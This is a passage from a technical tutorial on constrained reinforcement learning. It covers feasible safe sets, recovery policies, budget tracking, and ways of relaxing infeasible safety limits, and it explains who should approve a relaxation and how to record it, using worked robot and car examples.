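|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual update | 10 | 16,400 | 6.8 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 4,400 | 6.67 | 0 |
| PCPO | 1 | 2,000 | 6 | 0 |
| CRPO, tolerance 0.1 | 4 | 4,400 | 5.2 | 13 |
| FCPO, σ = 5 | 4 | 4,400 | 7.33 | 0 |

PCPO does best on time and excess here partly because the robot's cost is linear. With a neural network, a long projection could miss the limit or damage the policy, so PCPO's figures are the least likely to carry over.

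When costs are estimated from samples, noise can make a policy appear to exceed its budget. A robot whose true average cost is exactly its budget of 2 will appear over budget in almost half of all batches of 100 trips. Counting a violation only when the estimate exceeds the budget by two standard errors, here an average above about 2.28, removes most of these false alarms. This rule misses small but persistent excesses, so the engineer should also check the average over many batches.

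## Acting from a state already in violation or with the budget spent

The methods in the previous section correct a policy between rounds of training, but problems can also arise during an episode. For example, a robot may have used up its budget with four trips still to make, or a car may be too close to an obstacle to stop. The agent still needs to choose a good next action, and a policy trained only on safe states with budget remaining may not provide one.

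### Finding the states from which a violation is avoidable

The feasibility tutorial by Yang and colleagues works through an emergency-braking task in which the state is the car's speed v and its distance x from an obstacle. The car can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/20 metres to stop, which is 5 metres at a speed of 10 metres per second. A car at that speed 4 metres from the obstacle has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the collision.

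Most problems have no such formula, so a computer has to find the safe states. Let h(s) measure the violation in state s, with positive values for states that break the constraint. For the car, h is −x. When the outcome of each action is certain, the smallest worst violation that any policy can achieve from s is

F(s) = max(h(s), min over a of F(s′)),

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A state is safe if F(s) ≤ 0. The computer starts with F = h and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, and each pass looks one step further ahead. For the car, the result is F = v²/20 − x. On a grid of states, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can handle larger problems, but often without a guarantee.

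Looking too few steps ahead makes the estimated set of safe states too large. Each step in the braking simulation lasts 0.1 seconds. At 10 metres per second with full braking, the car covers 1 metre in the first step and 0.9 in the second, so a two-step check accepts any distance of at least 1.9 metres. The car actually needs ten steps and 5.5 metres to stop. That distance is slightly more than the formula gives because each step uses the speed at its start. Yang and colleagues found that a ten-step check gave nearly the correct set.

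A rule can also be too strict. The rule x ≥ kv² was tested with several values of k. With k = 0.05 it is the correct formula, but with k = 0.5 it requires 50 metres at 10 metres per second, when 5 metres is enough. In a second task, a simulated vehicle had to steer around an obstacle. Some of its trajectories started in states that failed a similarly strict rule and still avoided the obstacle. An agent outside the computed set should therefore keep trying to avoid the violation.

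Their training method maximises reward inside the safe set, and outside it ignores reward and minimises F. For the car 4 metres away, F is 1 metre. Full braking keeps F at 1 and coasting raises it, so the car learns to brake and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second instead of 10. A cost of 1 for any collision would give a much weaker training signal, because the car incurs it whether or not it brakes.

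### States that are safe for a given budget

The safe set above allows no violation at all. Brahmanage and Kumar, in their paper of March 2026, extend the idea to total costs. A state s is safe for a remaining budget δ if

m(s) ≤ δ,

where m(s) is the lowest expected future cost from s. When the delivery robot has seven trips to go, m is 7, because every trip costs at least 1. The robot is safe with 8 contacts left but not with 6, so it can be in trouble well before it has spent its budget.

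Their algorithm, BCRL, applies the same test to each action and, as described earlier, adjusts the budget for chance outcomes. Suppose the robot has 2 contacts left and one corridor to go. The corridor is clear half the time and otherwise contains crates that make 4 contacts unavoidable. Before the robot looks, m is 2, so its state is safe. If it finds crates, m rises to 4 but the exact remaining budget is still 2, so no action passes the test. BCRL instead sets the budget to 4 if there are crates and 0 if there are none, which averages 2 and always leaves a permitted action.

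When δ equals m(s), the agent is permitted only the actions with the lowest expected future cost, and it picks the one that earns the most reward. This is sensible when there is no spare budget, but it requires a feasible starting budget. If the operator enters a budget below the average of m over the starting states, the formulas set δ below m(s) from the first step and no action is permitted. The engineer then has to specify a fallback separately.

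Brahmanage and Kumar also tested BCRL on ship navigation, using recorded voyages in the Singapore Strait. BCRL succeeded 88% of the time and had a close-encounter rate of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships. CAPS, the policy-switching method, had a lower close-encounter rate of 0.23 but succeeded only 73% of the time. CCAC had the lowest rate, 0.11, but never succeeded.

### Recovery RL: a second policy for dangerous moments

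Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy minimises the risk of a violation. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. With γ_risk = 1, Q is the probability of a future violation. Smaller values give less weight to distant violations. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it if Q(s, a) is at most a threshold, ε_risk. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.

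The discount γ_risk has to suit the distance needed for recovery. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 1 metre per step and needs 5.5 metres to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the task policy never brakes. With γ_risk = 0.8, a crash that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the task policy keeps control until the crash is four steps away. The obstacle is then at most 4 metres ahead, and braking can no longer prevent the crash. With γ_risk = 0.9, the recovery policy takes control eight steps before the crash, in time to stop.

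The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at various points and sent it towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper to the block and added random movements once it was close. They used 20,000 recorded steps for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Collecting this data still requires causing violations, though under supervision.

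During later training, when the recovery policy acts in place of the task policy, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had caused the outcome. It can then learn that dangerous proposals don't help it reach the goal. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks: three with navigation from known positions, one with navigation from images, and two with block lifting. They also tested it on a surgical research robot that had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Their measure was

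(successes + 1)/(violations + 1),

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the real robot, where they ran each algorithm three times. On the block-lifting tasks, only the version that planned its recovery with a learned model did well.

An agent can score high on this measure without meeting a budget. An agent with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. At least on the basic block-lifting task, the planning version had the most successes and the fewest violations.

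Recovery RL acts only before the first violation, because every episode ends when one occurs. The factor (1 − c) also removes everything after that violation from the critic's estimate. A delivery robot that has to keep working after a contact needs an estimate that includes later contacts, such as m(s).

Later methods changed other parts of this design. BCRL trains a single policy on actions that fit the remaining budget, without a separate recovery policy. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual ways of correcting unsafe actions often slow down learning or add computation. These corrections substitute a preset action, draw new actions until one passes, or move to the nearest feasible action. Their method instead first trains a network to generate the feasible actions in each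 state, using a model that identifies which actions are feasible. A second policy then learns to choose among them.

On a robot arm and a path-planning task, they report better results than with the usual corrections, especially when the feasibility model was only approximate, but they don't guarantee that the agent meets its constraints. The method also doesn't specify what to do in states with no feasible action. Its training target spreads probability evenly over the feasible actions, so the formula divides by zero when there are none.

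### Keeping track of the remaining budget

An agent can only adjust to a shrinking budget if it knows how much is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, adapted an idea from control theory and made the remaining budget part of the state. It starts at z = d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ.

The division by γ accounts for discounting, so an unspent budget grows over time. Once z is below zero it stays there, because costs are never negative.

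Sauté RL minimises a task cost instead of maximising reward, and it replaces that cost with a constant n on every step where the remaining budget z is below zero. As n grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem in which overspending has an infinite task cost. Engineers can build the budget tracking and the modified cost into the environment, then train with any standard RL algorithm. If they vary the starting budget during training, one policy can serve a range of budgets.

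Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts the remaining budget into a limit on each action. The method, CPSS, checks the actions of a trained policy without retraining it. If R is the remaining budget and k the number of steps left, the limit is

τ = g · R/k,

where g lies between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action has a predicted cost above τ, CPSS substitutes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

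In the earlier example of ten deliveries with a total budget of 20, setting g = 1 gives a first limit of 20/10 = 2, so the robot has to go slow. After seven slow trips it has 13 contacts left for three trips. The limit is now 4.33, so the robot can go fast for the rest of the episode. It makes 19 contacts and earns 72, the same as under BCRL's rule, which puts the three fast trips first. Saving them for the end is safer if conditions may get worse, since the robot still has most of its budget when they do.

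When every action stays within the limit, the robot never spends more than an equal share of what remains, so R can't fall below zero. This argument is simpler than the paper's theorem, which requires the limits to add up to no more than the budget. In the example, the limits add up to about 31.8, although the robot spends only 19.

The guarantee also assumes that some action always meets the limit, which is false once the robot has exceeded its budget. With R = −1 and four trips left, the limit is −0.25, which no action can meet, so CPSS uses its fallback for the rest of the episode. The assumption can also fail with plenty of budget left. If the first trip can't be made with fewer than 3 contacts, the robot breaks its limit of 2, although it could finish all ten trips with 12 contacts. The opposite error is more dangerous. Coasting towards an obstacle may have a low cost now but make a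 crash unavoidable. CPSS reduces this danger by basing its cost on distance to other vehicles, but it doesn't compute m(s).

In four simulated driving tasks, CPSS cut the average collision rate to 0.0069, from 0.0822 for the same policy without a safety check. This comparison doesn't show whether tracking the budget works better than a fixed limit on each action. The tables report no rewards or journey times. In several tasks, they also give almost identical standard deviations for collision rate, a risk score and distance, which looks like a reporting error. The reduction is large enough to be interesting, but it needs to be replicated.

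### What one more violation costs

Suppose the robot has made 21 contacts in six trips, one over its budget of 20, and has four trips left. Its training objective determines whether it has any incentive to limit further contacts. The table gives the value of each route under five rules.

| Rule once the budget is spent | Fast | Slow | Slow, idle stop | Best choice | Further contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
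| Fixed λ of 2 per contact | 2 | 4 | 0 | Slow | 4 |
| Fixed λ of 1 per contact | 6 | 5 | 1 | Fast | 16 |
| Single penalty of 50, already paid | 10 | 6 | 2 | Fast | 16 |
| Reward replaced by −50 per trip | −50 | −50 | −50 | Any | 4 to 16 |
| Reward, minus 50 per trip, minus 2 per contact | −48 | −46 | −50 | Slow | 4 |

Under a fixed λ, each further contact adds a penalty of λ, just as it did before the budget ran out, because the budget enters the Lagrangian only as a constant. The robot therefore still goes slow if λ is above 4/3. Penalizing only the first overspend is worse, because contacts after it add no penalty.

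The fourth rule is the reward used in Sauté RL. In Sootla and colleagues' definition, the constant n doesn't depend on the action, and z can't recover. Every route is therefore equally good for the rest of the episode, and further contacts don't reduce the return. A trained network may still carry over cautious behavior from other states, but the objective doesn't reward it.

Their definition has a second gap when episodes have a fixed length, because the penalty on each step depends on the budget left before the action. On its last trip, a robot with 1 contact left could take the fast route, make 4 contacts and finish before any penalty applies. Checking the budget after the action closes this gap.

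A constant penalty per step also gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. That is useful if the robot can return to its dock, but harmful if a crash ends the episode.

Sauté RL trains the agent to stay within budget, so this matters only when bad luck uses up the budget or an operator enters one that no policy can meet. A simple fix, shown in the last row of the table, is to keep the reward and a per-contact penalty alongside the flat penalty. The slow route is then the best choice again, as long as the per-contact penalty is above 4/3.

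### Stopping, taking the least-cost action or calling a person

Stopping when the budget runs out, as many designers would make a robot do, is safe only if standing still is safe and the robot can stop in time. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway down the fast route with its budget spent. Finishing the route takes two minutes and causes one contact a minute. If it stands in the corridor, people bump into it 0.05 times a minute on average. It could also back into an alcove, which takes a minute, causes 0.5 contacts on average and leaves it out of everyone's way.

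| Fallback | Expected contacts in the next minute | Expected contacts in total |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the route | 1 | 2 |
| Stop and wait an hour for collection | 0.05 | 3 |
| Back into the alcove | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stop and call a person who arrives in 5 minutes | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Stopping for an hour causes the most contacts, but a rule that minimises immediate cost would choose it because it looks best for the next minute. CPSS's fallback has this weakness if it predicts risk only a short time ahead. A fallback that minimises future cost chooses the alcove when nobody is available. Its cost function needs to count people bumping into a stationary robot, because if it counts only contacts while the robot is moving, stopping will always appear to have zero cost.

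The braking task has the same limitation. Its only hazard is a stationary obstacle ahead, so braking harder can never increase the danger. On a real road, a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

Theile and colleagues mention an earlier method that replaces an unsafe action with a null action, but this doesn't always stop the system. For a car whose actions are accelerations, a null action keeps the car moving at the same speed.

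Calling a person gives the best result in the table if that person arrives within ten minutes; otherwise, the alcove is better. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. They suggest that when a recovery policy is hard to learn, the signal that would activate it could summon a human supervisor instead.

They found that the signal usually comes before the violation, but it may come too late for a person to act. If a driver needs 2 seconds to respond, a car at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres before the driver brakes and another 5 while stopping. A handover therefore needs at least 25 metres of warning, and with less, the car has to start braking by itself. False alarms matter too. If the delivery robot called for help on 2% of its 50,000 trips a year, somebody would have to answer 1,000 calls, most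 of them probably unnecessary.

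## Loosening limits that cannot be met

Researchers use "adaptive budget" for two different practices. A training schedule changes the budget while the agent learns but ends at the nominal budget, which is the number the designers asked for. A relaxation changes the nominal budget itself, usually because no policy can meet it. Engineers can choose a schedule on their own if training takes place in simulation, since the finished agent must still meet the nominal budget. A relaxation allows the finished agent to do more harm than someone had agreed to.

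### Schedules that end at the requested budget

When a strict budget stops an agent from learning its task, one remedy is to start with a loose budget and tighten it in preset steps. The drawback is that someone has to guess the right steps before training.

Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, take the steps from the agent's own progress. Their abbreviation, ACPO, is also the name of the average-cost algorithm described earlier. Training starts with a budget above the requested one and alternates between two stages:

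1. Maximise reward while cost stays within the current budget. The reward reached becomes a floor.
2. Minimise cost while reward stays at or above the floor. The cost reached becomes the next budget.

When both numbers stop changing, the cost may still be far from the requested budget d. The algorithm then sets

new budget = old budget + k · (d − old budget),

where k is a positive constant. If the policy is over budget, the algorithm also moves it to the nearest policy that meets the new budget. The two stages then resume.

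Schedules help with budgets that are hard to learn under, but not with impossible ones. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a budget of 4 and k is 0.5. If the designers asked for 2, the budget falls to 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. If they asked for 0.5, it falls to 2.25, 1.38 and 0.94, which is below the minimum achievable cost of 1. The published procedure returns a policy only when the current budget equals the requested one, so here it would never finish.

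Ma and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gymnasium tasks with a requested budget of 25 and five random seeds. They solved each stage with IPO, the logarithmic barrier method, so plain IPO is the closest comparison.

| Task | Adversarial: reward | Adversarial: cost | IPO: reward | IPO: cost | CPO: reward | CPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 26.5 | 26.9 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 19.8 | 27.7 |
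| Car Circle | 14.0 | 24.3 | 13.9 | 26.8 | 13.8 | 35.1 |
| Point Goal | 22.4 | 26.7 | 20.8 | 27.9 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| Point Circle | 27.1 | 1.1 | 31.5 | 6.2 | 32.7 | 12.9 |

The adversarial method earned the most reward on both Car tasks, but it finished slightly over budget on both Goal tasks. Ma and colleagues judge a cost by its distance from the budget in either direction. By that measure, the adversarial method's cost of 26.9 on Car Goal counts as better than PPO-Lagrangian's 21.0, although only PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit. On Point Circle the adversarial method was too cautious, and CPO earned 21% more reward while staying well within budget.

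A second experiment separates the effect of a schedule from that of the two stages. The four-legged robot Go1 had to follow speed commands under eight costs, each with a budget of 2. All the methods met their limits. IPO reached a normalised reward of 0.85 with fixed budgets and 0.86 with a preset schedule, so the schedule added almost nothing. The adversarial method reached 0.93. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the second stage, which lowers cost without giving up the reward already reached. They want the policy to meet the limit at the end of training and accept violations before then, so the method is unsuitable for learning on hardware that can hurt someone.

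### Thresholds inside the algorithm

Some algorithms leave the requested budget alone and adjust a threshold of their own. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method called D-ATACOM. It learns to predict the future violations that follow from each state, and it steers the robot's actions so that the mean of the worst predicted cases stays below a threshold δ. In principle δ should be zero, but the network's predictions are always slightly positive, so a threshold of zero would restrict exploration too much. After each episode, the algorithm therefore adjusts δ to bring

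predicted cost − δ close to actual cost − budget.

If the network predicts a cost of 3, the actual cost is 2 and the budget is 1, the threshold δ moves towards 2. When δ reaches 2, the prediction exceeds it by 1, just as the actual cost exceeds the budget by 1, so δ corrects for the network's overestimate. It probably also cancels part of the caution that comes from using worst-case predictions, because its update compares those predictions with costs that actually occurred.

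Günster and colleagues report that D-ATACOM behaved more safely during training than existing methods and reached similar or better final performance. It was faster and safer on tasks where reward and safety conflicted. On tasks where the best policy stayed within the constraints anyway, it learned more slowly because it explored more cautiously.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) adapts a planner's cost threshold to the current policy. Its method, SPOWL, trains a policy with a fixed cost limit of 0.1 and also searches for better action sequences in a learned model of the environment. It accepts a plan only if the predicted reward is at least the current policy's average and the predicted cost is at most the current policy's average, so the planner's threshold falls as the policy gets safer.

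Suppose the delivery robot's policy always makes the idle stop, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. The planner would accept the slow route without the stop, which earns 6 at the same cost. But if the policy always goes fast, the planner rejects the slow route because its reward is lower. So the planner can remove waste, but the policy's own training has to reduce excessive cost. Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations on a range of tasks and better results than with fixed planning thresholds. If the limit of 0.1 were impossible to meet, the policy's training would run into the usual problem, because one of its penalty coefficients grows at every step and never falls.

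A threshold may also move because its true value is not yet known. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the example of a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates the limit from noisy samples. A pessimistic version uses the strict end of the margin of error, and an optimistic one uses the loose end. Early in training, the margin is wide, so the pessimistic limit may be impossible to meet even when the true limit can be met. In that case, the remedy is to collect more data rather than loosen the limit.

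### Putting the goals in order

When a nominal budget cannot be met, one rule is to violate it as little as possible and then maximise reward. Methods that rank goals this way are called lexicographic, after dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a version in which each goal except the last has a threshold, and values beyond it count as equal to it. If the delivery robot has a budget of 2, all policies with a cost of 2 or less tie on safety, and the one with the highest reward is chosen. This is the ordinary constrained problem, and its solution has a reward of 7.33. If the budget is 0.5, no policy reaches the threshold, so lower cost is always better. The policies with the lowest cost, 1, tie on safety, and the one with the highest reward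 among them takes the slow route without the idle stop.

When several limits can't all be met, their order of priority determines which one absorbs the whole shortfall. The patrol robot was supposed to spend at least 60% of its time in each of two areas. If area A comes first and travel takes no time, the robot spends 60% of its time in A and 40% in B. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding limits one at a time, starting with the most important, and solving the constrained problem after each addition until it becomes infeasible. They object to an earlier method by Uchibe and Doya that ignores the most violated constraints whenever it can't improve everything together. An impossible limit may well be the most violated one, so this method could ignore it even if it is important.

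Their algorithm handles impossible thresholds less well than their definition does. Each update improves the most important goal that is below its threshold, while avoiding changes expected to harm more important goals. With a budget of 0.5, the delivery robot lowers its cost to 1 but never moves on to the next goal, so the idle stop may remain in its routine. An engineer can avoid this by first measuring the minimum achievable cost and then setting the threshold just above it.

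A designer can also create an impossible threshold by accident. In a maze from the same paper, the agent has to reach an exit and, as a lower priority, avoid bad tiles. The threshold for the first goal equals the exit's reward, R. With a discount factor of 0.99, an exit reached four steps later is worth only 0.96R, so an older method based on Q-learning treats that goal as unmet almost everywhere and ignores the bad tiles. Tercan and Prabhu's policy-gradient method avoids this problem but isn't reliable yet. In two small mazes, it reached a 90% success rate in 7 and 4 of 10 runs, respectively.

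A strict order also rules out even very favourable trades between goals, as the earlier example of a route with a cost of 0.99 showed. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes the order by keeping every policy within ε of the best value for the first goal, then optimising the next goal among those policies. With the three original routes and ε = 0.1, the delivery robot's limit becomes 1.1, so the robot goes fast on 3.3% of trips and earns 6.13.

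A limit set at the lowest achievable cost plus some slack can always be met, but it rises whenever that cost rises. If the building fills with crates and the lowest achievable cost rises to 3, the limit rises to 3.1 without anyone approving the change. Designers therefore have to keep the nominal budget as a fixed point of comparison.

### Putting a price on relaxation

Another approach is to let the algorithm loosen the budget but charge it for doing so. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this idea from supervised learning. Let s be the amount by which the budget rises above its nominal value d, and let h(s) be the price of that relaxation, with h(0) = 0. The problem becomes

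maximise J(π) − h(s), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + s.

For any given s, the best reward is V*(d + s), so the task is to find the s that maximises V*(d + s) − h(s). Raising s by a small amount ε adds about V*′(d + s) · ε to the reward and h′(s) · ε to the price. If the gain exceeds the price, more loosening is worthwhile, and if the price exceeds the gain, less is. The best s therefore satisfies

V*′(d + s) = h′(s),

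where marginal reward equals marginal price. Since V* is concave, its slope never rises as s grows. With a strictly convex price, the marginal price always rises, so there is only one best s. Ding and colleagues call it a resilient equilibrium. The slope of V* is also the multiplier, so at this point λ = h′(s).

For the delivery robot, take a nominal budget of 0.5 and a price of αs². The slope of the best-reward curve is 4/3 and the marginal price is 2αs, which gives

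s = 2/(3α).

The robot also needs s to be at least 0.5, because no policy has a cost below 1. If the formula gives less than that, the answer is s = 0.5.

| α | Loosening, s | Budget after loosening | Fast trips | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 5.6% | 6.22 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 3.83 | 94% | 9.78 |

With α at 4, the formula gives 0.17, which isn't enough, so the budget rises to 1 and the robot can take only the slow route. With α at 0.2, the limit has almost no effect. Any α above 4/3 gives the smallest possible relaxation, and any α below about 0.19, one-seventh of 4/3, removes the limit by letting the robot go fast on every trip.

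### The resilient algorithm

Ding and colleagues find the policy, the relaxation and the multiplier together. In the notation used here, each round has three updates with a step size η:

- Improve the policy for the reward minus λ times the cost.
- Change the relaxation to s + η(λ − h′(s)).
- Change the multiplier to λ + η(J_C(π) − d − s).

The second update loosens the budget when the multiplier λ is above the marginal penalty for loosening it, and tightens the budget when λ is below. The algorithm also keeps s and λ within fixed ranges. With a budget of 0.5, the robot's λ grew forever under the ordinary dual update. With the budget update added and α at 4, λ can settle at 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4, where the slow route is best and its cost equals the loosened budget.

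The theory assumes a weaker form of strict feasibility, in which some policy meets some loosened budget with room to spare. This is easy to satisfy because the algorithm can choose how much to loosen the budget. After T rounds with a step size of 1/√T, the average shortfall in reward minus the penalty for loosening, and the average constraint violation, both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Cutting either error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds.

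That violation is the excess over the loosened budget. With α at 0.2, the robot can have a violation close to zero while making 3.83 contacts per trip, more than seven times the designers' original limit. A report of "no violations" from a resilient method is therefore ambiguous unless it states which budget was used.

The guarantee covers averages over rounds, so the latest policy may still oscillate. A second, "optimistic" version adds a prediction to each update to stabilize learning. Its latest policy provably converges if the penalty for loosening the limits is strongly convex and all optimal policies share the same state-visit frequencies. Both results apply to finite problems where values are computed exactly. Ding and colleagues leave neural networks and learning from samples to future work.

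### Three experiments with infeasible limits

In their first experiment, Ding and colleagues used a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 5 actions. They write limits as minimum scores, and here they required a score of 8, although a linear program showed that the highest possible was 5.56. They tried penalty coefficients of 0.03, 0.2 and 1 for relaxing the limit and compared the results with an exact solution. The optimistic version converged to the right relaxation each time, but the basic version kept oscillating at the lowest coefficient. Higher coefficients led to less relaxation, as they should.

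In the second experiment, an agent moves between three locations. It earns reward in S0 and has to collect a discounted score of at least 7 in S1 and 9 in S2. Each step in S1 scores 1 and each step in S2 scores 1.2, so the limits require discounted times of 7 and 7.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted time available is 10, so the agent cannot meet both limits even if it never visits S0. Both versions relaxed the limits enough to make the problem feasible, and loosened one more than the other.

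The third experiment repeated the task on a 10 by 10 grid with three circular areas and the same two limits. Without relaxation, the algorithm produced a policy that never visited the rewarded area. With a price coefficient of 0.08, the robot divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

Ding and colleagues present this as a success for resilience, but it shows only that their method can find a compromise, not that the compromise is right. The two limits already require more time than is available, and every step in S0 leaves less for S1 and S2. If the limits matter more than the reward, staying out of S0 is the correct behaviour. The resilient policy visits S0 because the researchers set the penalty for loosening the limits low enough that some reward justified a larger violation. The experiments are also small, and none involves learning from noisy samples, so they provide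 little evidence of how the method would behave with a robot that learns from camera images.

### How the shape of the price matters

With a quadratic penalty, the algorithm will loosen any budget that limits reward, including one the agent could have met. The marginal penalty 2αs is zero at s = 0, so the first bit of loosening adds almost no penalty. Suppose the delivery robot has a feasible budget of 2 and α is 1. The formula again gives s = 0.67, so the budget rises to 2.67 and the share of fast trips goes from 33% to 56%. The robot makes a third more contacts, even though it could have met the original budget.

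*Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies a quadratic penalty to constraints in language-model training, notes that the original limits return as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity. For a feasible budget, a high coefficient does keep the relaxation small. With α at 100, the robot's budget of 2 rises by less than 0.01.

With a linear penalty, h(s) = βs, every unit of relaxation instead adds the same amount, β. If β is above 4/3, the penalty for loosening the robot's budget always exceeds the benefit, so a budget of 2 stays at 2, and a budget of 0.5 rises only to 1, the smallest budget the robot can meet. If β is below 4/3, the budget rises to 4. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that, for constraints that apply to individual data points, a linear penalty is equivalent to capping the multipliers. The same holds for the robot, so the cap of 5 from an earlier section was already a relaxation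 with a penalty of 5 per contact.

The shape of the penalty for relaxing limits also affects how a shortfall is divided among them. Under a quadratic penalty, each relaxation is proportional to its multiplier, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives, so every binding limit is loosened a little. A linear penalty tends to loosen only a few limits. The patrol robot's two requirements add up to 120% of its time, so they must be reduced by a total of 20 percentage points. Suppose the penalty for relaxing area A's requirement is three times the penalty for relaxing area B's.

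| Rule | Time in A | Time in B |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic price, equal | 50% | 50% |
| Quadratic price, three times as high for A | 55% | 45% |
| Linear price, three times as high for A | 60% | 40% |
| Order of goals, A first | 60% | 40% |

For safety limits, a high enough linear penalty on loosening is the better default because it does not loosen limits that can be met. A quadratic penalty suits limits that were rough guesses, or cases where it would be unfair for one group to bear the whole shortfall.

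### Stopping and asking a person

The ordering and pricing rules both produce a policy without further human involvement. An engineer can instead make the training software stop when tests indicate that the nominal budget cannot be met. The decision then goes back to the people who set the budget, because they have options that no training algorithm has.

Suppose the budget of 0.5 came from a yearly limit of 25,000 contacts spread over 50,000 trips. At one contact per trip, the operator could meet the yearly limit by making only 25,000 trips. The building manager could clear the slow route, or the designer could add sensors that lower the minimum cost. If the limit exists to prevent injuries, softer padding might halve the chance that a contact hurts someone. Each of these changes keeps the original level of risk. A resilient algorithm cannot find them because it changes only the policy and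 the budget.

Leaving the robot in its dock leads to more contacts than letting it use the slow route if people carry the parcels meanwhile and touch 1.5 obstacles per trip, like the couriers in the earlier example. Whoever decides whether to stop the robot needs that comparison as well as the robot's figures. This rule works only before deployment or between tasks. A robot halfway down a corridor can't wait for people to decide, so somebody has to approve its fallback in advance.

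The three rules can work together. A safety manager might approve in advance any relaxation up to 1.1 contacts per trip, provided the robot violates the nominal budget as little as possible. With the present routes, the robot would get a budget of 1 and training could continue. If crates later raised the minimum to 1.3, training would stop until the manager decided what to do.

### Who sets the price and who approves the result

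Ding and colleagues call the penalty for loosening a limit "user-defined" but don't say who the user should be. Choosing α is also hard because its effect, like that of a penalty weight, depends on the units of reward and cost. If the company makes a routine change to the reward function, multiplying every reward by 10, and leaves α at 4, the robot's safety budget rises from 1 to 2.17 and the robot goes fast on 39% of trips.

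The people who set the nominal budget should therefore choose α by its consequences. Engineers can show them a table like the one above, with the resulting contacts and deliveries for several values of α, and ask which row is acceptable. The same people should also set a maximum for s that applies whatever the value of α, which protects the limit if someone later rescales the reward.

Who can approve a relaxation should depend on who bears the harm. The operator can decide to loosen a limit on energy use or wear, because it pays for them. But if the limit protects other people from injury, the operator gains from loosening it and shouldn't be the only one to approve the change. Whoever set the tolerated risk should make that decision after hearing from the people exposed to it. If the nominal budget is already at a legal limit or the upper boundary of tolerable risk, nobody in the company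 can approve a higher one, and the remaining options are to change the system or not use it.

Engineers supply the evidence for a decision to loosen a limit, but they shouldn't make that decision by changing a setting in a training script. A team with a deadline and a rising λ may be tempted to do this, because lowering α loosens the budget and the log will then show a policy that meets it.

### What to record

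The record of a loosened limit should include the designers' original limit, why it wasn't met and who accepted the looser one. For the delivery robot, this record could be short.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Nominal budget and its grounds | 0.5 contacts per trip, from a yearly limit of 25,000 |
| Evidence that it is impossible | Every route has a cost of at least 1 |
| Alternatives considered | Fewer trips, a cleared route, better sensors |
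| Rule and settings | Least violation, then reward; ceiling of 1.1 |
| Loosened budget | 1 contact per trip |
| Measured result | Average cost of the final policy, compared with both 0.5 and 1 |
| Approval | Name, date and the people consulted |
| Review | After six months, or when the routes change |

Engineers who loosen a budget should state whether they have proved that it cannot be met or have only failed to find a policy that meets it. If their only evidence is that five training runs stopped at a cost of 1.2, they should set an early date to review the looser budget, since a better algorithm may later meet the nominal one.

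Every later relaxation has to start from the original nominal budget, not the last one approved. With α at 4, the robot's budget rises from 0.5 to 1. If the team then records 1 as the new nominal budget and runs the algorithm again, the budget rises by another 0.17, because the penalty for loosening it starts from zero again. Each review that repeats this adds the same amount. After 18 reviews the budget is 4 and the robot always goes fast, even though the penalty was meant to keep it on the slow route.

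## Learning budgets from demonstrations, preferences and feedback

The methods described so far rely on someone stating the nominal budget as a number. Many people who know a job well can't do that, but they can demonstrate the job, choose between two examples or point out an unsafe one. Several algorithms try to learn a limit from such input. Some learn the cost function, some the budget and some both, but all leave at least one important choice to a person.

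### What behaviour can reveal

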